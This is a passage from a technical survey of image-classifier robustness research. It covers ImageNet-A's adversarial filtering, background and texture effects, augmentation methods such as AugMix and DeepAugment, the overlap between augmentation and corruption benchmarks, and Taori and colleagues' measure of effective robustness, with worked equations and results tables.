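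More data had mixed effects. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection, added 9.2 points. Pretraining on Places365, a collection of labelled scenes, added nothing, although earlier work had suggested that networks trained on scenes learn different features. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained the baseline further on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the rest, where it scored below 2%. The training share had only 30 photographs per class, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of training on many more such photographs.

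Changes to the network helped most, so Hendrycks and colleagues hoped for further gains from architecture. Res2Net-50 follows the general plan of ResNet-50 but uses blocks that process several scales at once. Without any extra data, it scored 14.6%, more than ResNet-50 did after pretraining on ten times as many pictures. Size also helped. ResNet-152 beat ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A, though the two had almost the same mCE on ImageNet-C.

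DeiT's score is weaker evidence than it appears, because its training included Mixup and other heavy augmentation. DeiT-small scored 4.5 points higher than Res2Net-50, which has about as many parameters, but Mixup alone had added 4.4 points to ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that Mixup might account for the whole difference.

Later results further weaken the case for architecture. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested two public versions of ResNet-50 with identical designs from the same software library. The older version scored 0.21% on ImageNet-A, and the newer one, trained with more augmentation, scored 16.62%. Even measured from the 2.17% baseline, the newer training added over 14 points, more than switching to Res2Net-50 did. The original experiments therefore underestimated how much a better training procedure could improve an old design's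 accuracy.

### The bend in the accuracy curve

Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. On most natural shifts, the results for standard networks lie close to a smooth trend, but on ImageNet-A the trend bends sharply at ResNet-50. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance, while for more accurate networks each extra percentage point on ImageNet corresponds to at least eight on ImageNet-A.

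The filtering explains much of this shape. Let $A$ be the network that does the filtering and $B$ a network under test. If the test contained every photograph that $A$ got wrong, the expected score of $B$ would be

$$\mathbb{P}(B\text{ right}\mid A\text{ wrong})=\frac{\mathbb{P}(B\text{ right and }A\text{ wrong})}{\mathbb{P}(A\text{ wrong})}.$$

If $B$ makes exactly the same mistakes as $A$, it scores zero, however good both are on other pictures. Only about 11% of the dragonfly photographs remained after filtering, so a network that corrects the filter's mistakes on 1% of all the downloads would gain about nine points on the remaining photographs. The cap on repeated confusions and the selection by hand complicate the real case, but a modest general improvement should still raise the score steeply.

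A jump from 2% to 28% therefore comes partly from higher accuracy on all pictures and partly from making different mistakes from ResNet-50, so it doesn't represent a proportional gain in robustness. Low scores are hard to interpret too. AlexNet scored 1.77% and ResNet-18 scored 1.15%, although AlexNet makes far more errors on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ResNet-18 probably scored lower because it is similar to ResNet-50, the network used to select the pictures.

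Hendrycks and colleagues' photographs fooled many networks besides the one used to select them. DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 did no better than the baseline, so these networks share weaknesses. But the claim that the photographs "transfer" to every design is too strong. Basart defines transfer as an unseen model scoring no better, on average, than the model used for filtering, and Res2Net-152 and DeiT-base both scored better, though still far below people.

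The same thing had happened with SWAG, an adversarially filtered language test of common sense. When it was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new language model, BERT, scored 86%. Taori and colleagues took this as further evidence that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for a particular class of existing models.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem more systematically, using each of 18 language models in turn as the filter. Stronger filters generally produced harder tests for every model. But the ranking of the models changed with the filter, and the tests were especially hard for models built on the same pretrained network as the filter. Filtering also favoured examples whose labels human annotators had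 disagreed about. This last problem seems small in ImageNet-A because its photographs were checked by hand. When Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, had volunteers recheck the 7,500 photographs, only 127 were removed for showing several classes or being unrecognisable.

Results from object detectors, networks that both locate and name objects, seem to contradict Taori and colleagues' explanation but are compatible with it. For *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), Lau, Kim and colleagues collected 7,934 photographs on which a detector called EfficientDet-D7 had made confident mistakes. Newer detectors did no better on them than much older ones, and Lau and colleagues concluded that more accurate models were not more robust. However, EfficientDet-D7 was the most accurate detector they tested, so none of the others lay above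 the point where a bend would appear. Its smaller relative EfficientDet-D4 beat it on the new photographs (15.0 against 13.6 on the standard detection score), despite doing worse on ordinary ones.

### Why the photographs are hard

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described the networks' mistakes. Many involved the background. The networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. Other mistakes came from applying a visual pattern too broadly, as when a network classified a digital clock as a keyboard, or thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. Networks also relied too much on colour and texture. Their answers could be unstable too, and for different pictures of the same swimming alligator they included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.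 Hendrycks and colleagues did not report how common each kind of mistake was.

Li and colleagues tested how the background affected accuracy. They noticed that the objects in ImageNet-A are often small, with cluttered or unusual surroundings, such as a stingray lying on the shore. Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each photograph, and the researchers gave the networks only the contents of the box, enlarged to the normal input size. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.2%. A much stronger network, an EfficientNet-B7 trained partly on adversarial examples, rose from 44.7% to 59.6%.

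This cropping removes the background and also enlarges the object. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues also classified the crops at roughly the size the object had in the original input. ResNet-50 then scored 16.9%, so about two thirds of its gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object.

Some of the gain doesn't require anyone to mark where the object is. Taesiri and colleagues enlarged each photograph and kept only its centre, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58% because the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be near the middle. A detector also found more objects per picture in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet. Taesiri and colleagues warned that a network could improve on the test by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting better at recognising objects in unusual forms.

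Experiments with artificial scenes, which can vary size, position and background separately, support this account. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto backgrounds from which they had erased the original object. When the object filled a quarter of the picture, in the centre of a background from another class, ResNet-50 named it correctly 46.6% of the time. When it filled a sixteenth, accuracy fell to 8.7%. Accuracy at that smaller size was 38.6% on the object's own background, so the network relied heavily on the background.

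Data augmentation did not reliably fix this. A ResNet-50 trained with more augmentation was four points more accurate than the plain version on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but less accurate when the object was pasted into a corner of an unrelated background (36.4% against 46.6% for the largest objects). The objects were pasted as rectangles, which look unnatural, so the exact figures may not hold for real photographs.

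In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) pasted 614 objects onto 867 plain natural backgrounds at different sizes, positions and rotations. Larger networks, and networks pretrained on more pictures, were less sensitive to all three, and the improvement was greatest for small objects. This may be why both size and pretraining help on ImageNet-A. Djolonga and colleagues also found that most networks did substantially better on ImageNet-A when tested at the best image resolution, without further training. Comparisons between designs can therefore mislead if one network receives larger images than another.

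Whether errors caused by clutter should count against a classifier depends on how it is used. Li and colleagues argue that many practical systems first locate an object and then classify it, so the classifier never has to process the whole scene. A classifier used alone does have to, and people can recognize objects in cluttered scenes without having them located first.

Clutter is only part of the difficulty. Li and colleagues built a second test, ImageNet-A-Plus, from 3,286 photographs that ResNet-50 still got wrong after cropping. They trimmed each photograph so that the object filled a normal share of the picture. The strongest EfficientNet scored 49.6%, while two people they had trained on the classes scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a random sample of 600. The remaining mistakes included a chameleon classified as a lynx and a red fox classified as a flamingo, which Li and colleagues attributed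 to the animals' unusual shapes in those pictures.

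## 2019–2021: Data augmentation as a remedy

### Training on one corruption at a time

Training a network on blurred pictures is the obvious way to improve its accuracy on them. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took a VGG-16 that already recognised sharp photographs and trained it for three more passes through the ImageNet training images, with some of the images out of focus to varying degrees. Its top-5 accuracy on strongly out-of-focus pictures rose from 61.0% to 87.0%, and accuracy on sharp pictures hardly changed.

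The benefit carried over to camera shake, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 80.8%, but not to horizontal motion blur, where it fell from 83.3% to 80.7%. Training on camera shake instead raised accuracy on all three kinds of blur, possibly because camera shake follows a different path in each picture and so provides more varied training data. Researchers later cited these experiments mainly for the failure to generalize, although Vasiljevic and colleagues reported "a fair amount of generalization".

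Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found a starker failure with noise. They trained versions of ResNet-50 on photographs from 16 broad classes, such as dog and car. A network trained on one kind of distortion outperformed human volunteers on it, but the benefit did not always carry over to similar distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks to people much like uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. Yet a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise.

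Training on other kinds of noise transfers better. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise of varying strength, and its accuracy on impulse noise rose from 42% to 68%. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, using every available ImageNet-C corruption except the one to be tested. Accuracy rose from 54% to 90% on impulse noise and from 82% to 90% on contrast changes. The training set often included corruptions similar to the held-out one, which makes the test easier, but few are similar to contrast changes.

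Training on many kinds of corruption therefore seemed to work better than training on one. But ImageNet-C's rules discouraged training on the benchmark's own corruptions, so researchers looked for other ways to vary the training images.

### Texture bias and stylised images

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, proposed texture bias as a reason for the networks' fragility. Networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects more by surface texture than by shape, and noise, snow and compression can ruin an object's texture while leaving its outline intact.

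"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" (2019) separated shape from texture with style transfer, in which a neural network redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. One test image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labeled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and no cat was among its top three guesses. On a close-up of elephant skin with no animal outline, its confidence in "Indian elephant" was 81.4%. When shape and texture conflict, people mostly go by shape.

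Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues then built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting each training photograph in the style of an arbitrary painting. Texture no longer helped to identify the object, and a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures learned to rely on shape instead. The design of the network had not changed, so texture bias comes at least partly from the training images.

Training on a mixture of ordinary and stylised photographs lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C by about seven points, but raised its error on clean images from 23.9% to 25.4%. The improvement varied by corruption type, with corruption error falling from 80 to 66 on Gaussian noise and from 78 to 68 on snow but staying at 80 on zoom blur.

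It is less clear that the switch to shape caused the improvement. Stylising the training images also changes their colours and fine detail, and other augmentations achieved more without repainting the images. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a large 2024 evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper in which several explanations of robustness based on such biases did not hold up.

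### AugMix

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) applies short chains of random edits to a training picture and averages the results with the original. The aim was to vary the pictures while keeping them recognisable. Long chains also add variety, but they soon degrade a picture beyond recognition.

For each training image $x$, the program builds three chains. Each chain applies one, two or three random operations, with equal probability. The operations include rotating, shifting, posterising (reducing the number of colour levels) and solarising (inverting the brightest pixels). The program then draws three weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to one. At the default setting, every such combination is equally likely. Finally it draws a number $m$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, which is uniform at the default setting,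 and blends the mixture with the original:

$$x_{\text{aug}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x),\qquad x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}.$$

If $x$ is a photograph of a lighthouse, one chain might rotate it, another might shift and posterise it, and the third might solarise, rotate and shift it. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $m=0.4$, the original makes up 40% of the final picture and the chains make up 30%, 18% and 12%. Suppose the pixel at one position has a brightness of 200 in the original and 100, 180 and 60 in the three altered versions. The mixture of chains gives $0.5\times100+0.3\times180+0.2\times60=116$, and the final brightness is $0.4\times200+0.6\times116\approx150$. The final picture shows the lighthouse with faint, displaced copies of itself.

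The program does this twice for every photograph, with fresh random choices, and the network classifies the original and both copies. Each answer is a list of probabilities over the classes: $p_0$ for the original, $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the copies. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2).$$

The term $\mathcal{L}(p_0,y)$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, and it applies only to the original photograph. The other term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the three answers disagree, and $\lambda$ sets its importance. With $M=(p_0+p_1+p_2)/3$ as the average answer,

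$$\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2)=\frac13\sum_{j=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\|\,M),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)=\sum_{k}p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{M(k)},$$

where $k$ runs over the classes. Suppose there were only two classes, and the network gave "lighthouse" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for each copy. The average is 0.7, the three KL terms are 0.116, 0.023 and 0.023, and the divergence is 0.054. It would be zero if all three answers agreed. Training on this loss therefore pushes the network to give the same answer whether or not a picture has ghosts in it.

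On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, AugMix cut the average error of four networks from 29.0% to 12.5%. The next best method, Mixup, reached 23.5%. The error on clean images was about 5% with or without AugMix, so the improvement was specific to corrupted images.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured what each component contributed, using a Wide ResNet network. With ordinary training, the network had an error rate of 26.9% on CIFAR-10-C and 53.3% on CIFAR-100-C, a version with 100 classes.

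| Training images | CIFAR-10-C error, without and with the consistency loss (%) | CIFAR-100-C error, without and with the consistency loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One random chain | 17.0 and 14.7 | 43.6 and 40.8 |
| Three chains, mixed | 13.1 and 11.2 | 39.8 and 35.9 |

The random operations alone account for most of the gain. Mixing lowers the error by about four more percentage points, and the loss lowers it by another two on CIFAR-10-C and four on CIFAR-100-C. More mixing can also increase the error, as when applying AugMix on top of Mixup raised the CIFAR-10-C error from 11.2% to 13.3%.

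On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Random operations without mixing or the consistency loss lowered mCE only to 76.1, so mixing and the loss probably matter more for large photographs. Combining AugMix with stylised images lowered mCE to 64.9 but raised clean error to 25.2%. AugMix also made predictions more stable, reducing the mean flip rate on ImageNet-P from 57.2 to 37.4.

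The starting mCE of 80.6 is about four points worse than the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for the same design and clean error. Small differences in training can evidently change the score as much as some augmentation methods do, so the gain over a paper's own baseline is more informative than the final score.

### DeepAugment

AugMix draws on a short list of hand-picked edits. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues developed DeepAugment, which produces stranger distortions by damaging an image-to-image neural network and passing photographs through it. They used both EDSR, which sharpens low-resolution images, and CAE, which compresses images and reconstructs them.

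An image-to-image network normally returns nearly the same scene it is given. DeepAugment distorts the output by changing the network's weights, the learned numbers that define it. It sets some to zero, reverses their signs or transposes them, and chooses new weight changes about every twenty images. It also alters the signals that pass between randomly chosen layers. The objects usually remain recognisable, but colours, edges and textures change in ways that depend on the photograph. The classifier then trains on the original photographs and one distorted copy of each photograph per network.

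The following scores all come from the same set of experiments, so they share a baseline.

| Network and training | Clean error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| with adversarial training | 46.2 | 94.0 |
| with stylised images | 25.4 | 69.3 |
| with speckle noise | 24.2 | 68.3 |
| with pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 22.4 | 65.8 |
| with AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 |
| with DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 |
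| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 20.7 | 66.7 |
| with pretraining on Instagram | 17.8 | 51.7 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1 | 44.5 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 23 points, although the network became slightly less accurate on clean images. For ResNeXt-101, the combination gave an mCE seven points lower than pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures did, even though the pretrained network was more accurate on clean images. Augmentation therefore did more on this benchmark than make networks better in general.

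Used alone, distortions from the two image-to-image networks gave an mCE of 64.0 for EDSR and 67.0 for CAE. EDSR's largest effect was on pixelation, where the corruption error fell from 77 to 46, as might be expected of a network built to restore low-resolution images. CAE was built for compression but did not help against JPEG compression (78 against 77).

### Overlap with the test corruptions

Hendrycks and colleagues described the augmentations in AugMix and DeepAugment as disjoint from ImageNet-C's corruptions, which is true of the lists of operations. AugMix excludes AutoAugment's contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations, as well as Cutout, which blanks out part of the image, and it uses no blur or noise.

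*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, by Eric Mintun, Alexander Kirillov and Saining Xie of Facebook AI Research, argues that different operations can produce similar pictures. Overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph, for example, looks like motion blur. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on overlaid geometric edits did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images, while overlaid colour edits gave no benefit. Solarising a picture scatters bright pixels through it, much as impulse noise does.

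AugMix's scores fit this account. It cut corruption error on ImageNet-C by 18 points on motion blur and 14 on zoom blur, but by only 7 on brightness changes and 8 on fog. Training with speckle noise, one of ImageNet-C's extra corruptions, shows the pattern more clearly. About 70% of its gain in the table above came from Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, and it didn't improve results on fog or zoom blur.

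Mintun and colleagues turned similarity into a number. They took a network trained only with ordinary augmentation and recorded the features in its last hidden layer, the values from which it computes its answer. For any edit or corruption $t$, let $f(t)$ be the average change that $t$ causes in these features. The distance between an augmentation method $p_a$ and a corruption $p_c$ is then

$$d(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|,$$

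where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 edits that the method might make. The formula uses the closest edit, not the average one, because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

They then trained a network on each of the 512 possible subsets of nine simple edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error, so edits closer to a corruption usually led to fewer errors on it. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary photographs that the features represent it poorly.

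If the gains from augmentation depend on its similarity to the test corruptions, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To check, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten whose effects on a network's features differed most from those of the ImageNet-C corruptions. The benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, includes sparkles, checkerboards that hide parts of the picture, and ripples of a single frequency. The researchers set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would have about the same error rate on both benchmarks, and fixed the selection procedure before seeing the augmentation methods' scores.

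| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Every augmentation method gained less on the new corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square of the image, matched AugMix on ImageNet-C, but its gain fell from 8.8 points to 1.1 on the new corruptions. AugMix kept about 60% of its gain, and its combination with DeepAugment kept 55%. Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, which is evidence that ImageNet-C-bar is not simply harder.

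The gains varied widely by corruption. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on single-frequency ripples by 31 points but on dark sparkles by only about two. AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian still beat ordinary training on average, but only because of two of the ten corruptions.

These results weaken the claim that the augmentations and test corruptions are disjoint, but a method that keeps half its advantage on deliberately dissimilar corruptions has still taught the network something general. Mintun and colleagues recommended treating corruptions like any other data, with one group for developing a method and a dissimilar group for the final test. They also suggested that similarity might explain why the ImageNet-R paper and the study of 204 networks reached different conclusions about real-world corruptions. The two studies used different datasets, and an augmentation may resemble the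 corruptions in one more than in the other.

### Gains and losses by frequency

Two years earlier, Yin and colleagues had asked the related question of why training on noise makes some other corruptions harder. They broke images down with the Fourier transform, which expresses a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as grain and sharp edges. Most of the signal strength in natural photographs is in the low frequencies. Noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph. Fog and reduced contrast act mainly on the low frequencies.

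Networks can use detail that people can barely see. Yin and colleagues removed everything but the high frequencies from images, which left them looking almost blank. A network trained on such images still classified about half of them correctly. Ordinary training does not penalize a network for using this detail, and a little noise destroys it.

To measure a network's sensitivity to different frequencies, Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to the test images, always at the same strength, and recorded the error. A normally trained network was vulnerable to all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise or adversarial examples made networks much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest. Accuracy on twelve ImageNet-C corruptions followed the same pattern. AutoAugment, in the last column, is a set of image-edit combinations that a search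 program chose to maximise accuracy on uncorrupted images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast edits.

| Test images | Ordinary ResNet-50, accuracy (%) | Trained with Gaussian noise (%) | Trained with AutoAugment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 58.0 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 50.7 |
| Zoom blur | 36.6 | 36.5 | 34.0 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 65.3 |
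| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 56.6 |
| Average of twelve corruptions | 50.9 | 57.4 | 58.8 |

Training on noise lowered accuracy by about ten points on fog and nine on contrast, while AutoAugment's more varied edits improved both. Average accuracy can hide such losses. On CIFAR-10-C, noise training raised it from 77% to 83%, but the mCE fell only from the ordinary network's baseline of 100 to 98. AutoAugment lowered the mCE to 64. The AugMix team ran the same test with single waves and found that their network stayed robust at low frequencies and became more robust at middle and high ones.

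The frequency account works less well at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise", random patterns with the same strength at each frequency as real fog. The network's accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%, when by the frequency account it should have risen. They suggested that networks learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural photographs are concentrated in the low frequencies. The result is also consistent with the similarity account, since two patterns may share their frequencies and still look quite different.

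In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. They also changed these sensitivities directly by adding a term to the training loss, which improved accuracy on robustness tests.

### Augmentation in later networks

Vision transformers benefit greatly from augmentation. *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet with only basic cropping and flipping had an error of 66.9% on ImageNet-C. With Mixup and RandAugment, which applies random edits from AutoAugment's list, the error was 44.7%. The second network also trained for 500 passes through the data instead of 200, but the extra training alone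 is unlikely to explain the difference, since doubling the basic training from 100 passes to 200 had not helped. AutoAugment's list includes brightness and contrast changes, which may overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions, but the error on ImageNet-C-bar fell just as much, from 64.8% to 40.9%.

Part of this improvement came from higher general accuracy, as clean error fell from 28.7% to 20.3%, but the gap between clean and corrupted error also shrank, from 38 points to 24. Trinh and colleagues' own method multiplies the network's weights by random numbers close to one during training and does not alter the images. It lowered ImageNet-C error by 11 points with basic augmentation but by only 1.5 points on top of Mixup and RandAugment, so perturbing the weights and augmenting the data seem to provide much the same benefit.

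Yang and colleagues tested several methods on both benchmarks in 2026. Their "modern recipe" combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation. Their own method, Suppress and Diversify, changes the filters in the first stage of the network early in training. It keeps the half whose outputs change least when the images are corrupted, and replaces the rest with flipped and rearranged copies of the ones it kept.

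| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C | mCE on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Modern recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Modern recipe with Suppress and Diversify | 79.5 | 61.5 | 65.0 |

AugMix gained only 3.9 points on ImageNet-C here, about a third of its original gain, which again suggests that details of training matter a great deal. Mixup and the modern recipe helped more on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, so gains from augmentation do not always shrink as Mintun and colleagues found. The recipe's gain of 10 to 13 points is hard to attribute to augmentation alone, because the recipe also changed the optimisation and clean accuracy rose by five points. The gain also depended on the network. MobileNetV2, a small network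 for mobile devices, had an mCE of 86.2 on ImageNet-C with ordinary training and 86.1 with the recipe.

Suppress and Diversify lowered the recipe's ImageNet-C score by another five points but its ImageNet-C-bar score by only about one, and it reduced clean accuracy by 1.2 points. When Yang and colleagues added it to AugMix, the mCE fell from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but rose slightly on ImageNet-C-bar, from 74.8 to 75.4.

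## 2020: Effective robustness, or separating robustness from accuracy

Hendrycks and Dietterich had tried to separate robustness from general accuracy by subtracting a network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones, so a ten-point loss counted equally against a weak network and a strong one. Taori and colleagues instead compared each network's robustness with that of other networks with the same clean accuracy.

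"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" uses two hypothetical networks to show why accuracy under a distribution shift is not enough to measure robustness. The first network scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% under the shift, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is one point ahead under the shift, but it lost 14 points where the first lost only 5. Its lead might come entirely from being better at recognising objects in general.

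### The baseline curve

To find out what ordinary accuracy predicts, Taori and colleagues used 78 "standard" networks, which had trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet and without any method meant to improve robustness. They plotted each network's accuracy under a shift against its ordinary accuracy and fitted a line to the points. The line fits best after a logit transform of both accuracies. For an accuracy $a$ between 0 and 1,

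$$\text{logit}(a)=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The logit transform stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain or lose. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the logit, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70.

Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be the ordinary accuracy of network $f$ and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy under the shift. If the fitted line has slope $m$ and intercept $b$, the baseline $\beta$ is the accuracy that the line predicts:

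$$\text{logit}\big(\beta(x)\big)=m\,\text{logit}(x)+b.$$

Effective robustness is the network's distance above or below this prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.6. A network with an ordinary accuracy of 76% has a logit of 1.15. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.55, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 63.5% under the shift. If the network scores 65%, its effective robustness is +1.5 points.

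A network can have high effective robustness and still be inaccurate. Miller, Taori and colleagues point out in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that mixing a network's answers with random guesses lifts it above the line. If a network that scores exactly the predicted 76% and 63.5% guesses at random among the 1,000 classes on half of the pictures, its scores fall to about 38% and 32%. The line predicts only 25% for a network at 38%, so the network now has an effective robustness of +6.6 points.

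Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness. If $f'$ is the network that results from applying some method to $f$, then

$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f).$$

The guessing network has a relative robustness of about −32 points. Taori and colleagues count a method as useful only if its effective and relative robustness are both positive.

### 204 networks on seven natural shifts

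Besides the 78 standard networks, the study included 86 with some robustness method, such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 trained on much more data. Altogether the researchers tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. Most of the conditions were synthetic, including 38 versions of image corruptions and several adversarial attacks. Seven shifts counted as natural:

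| Natural shift | Test images | Accuracy used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | The re-collected ImageNet test set | ImageNet |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes, 113 shared classes | ImageNet, same classes |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, main frames | Video frames, 30 broad classes | ImageNet, same classes |
| YTBB-Robust, main frames | YouTube video frames, 24 broad classes | ImageNet, same classes |
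| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frames | The hardest of up to 20 similar frames around each main frame | Main frames |
| YTBB-Robust, worst frames | The same for the YouTube frames | Main frames |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | ImageNet, same classes |

Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on the first four shifts well. The measure of fit, $r^2$, is 1 when all the points lie exactly on the fitted line. It was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, 0.95 for the main frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 for those of YTBB-Robust, whose classes match ImageNet's less well. The trend on ImageNet-A bends at ResNet-50, so the researchers fitted a separate line on each side.

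Few networks rose above the lines. Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, the main exceptions on ImageNetV2 had all trained on far more data:

| Network | Extra training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt networks | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million images from Google's JFT collection | +1.1 |
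| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 |

So more data did not always help. The last two networks used the same collection and had opposite results, though they also differ in design and training. EfficientNet-L2 learned by self-training, in which an earlier network supplies labels for the extra images.

The gains are also small. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, while a standard network of the same accuracy would have lost 8.6. Chance alone can move a score by about a point, and some standard networks were as far from the line. GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network with no robustness method, had an effective robustness of +1.0. The evidence for extra data is stronger than any one of these figures because networks trained on it were above the line on several shifts.

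Taori and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of data by training networks on between a half and a thirty-second of the ImageNet training images and, in another experiment, on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. They suggested two possibilities that removing images at random cannot test: extra data might help only if it is more diverse, or only once the dataset is larger than ImageNet.

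### Whether synthetic tests predict natural robustness

DeepAugment combined with AugMix gave ResNet-50 an effective robustness of +14.2 points on ImageNet-C's corruptions. DeepAugment gave none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. To see how general this pattern was, Taori and colleagues looked at networks with robustness methods or extra data and correlated their effective robustness on natural shifts with their robustness to synthetic ones (corruptions and adversarial attacks).

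| Natural shift | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, main frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, main frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

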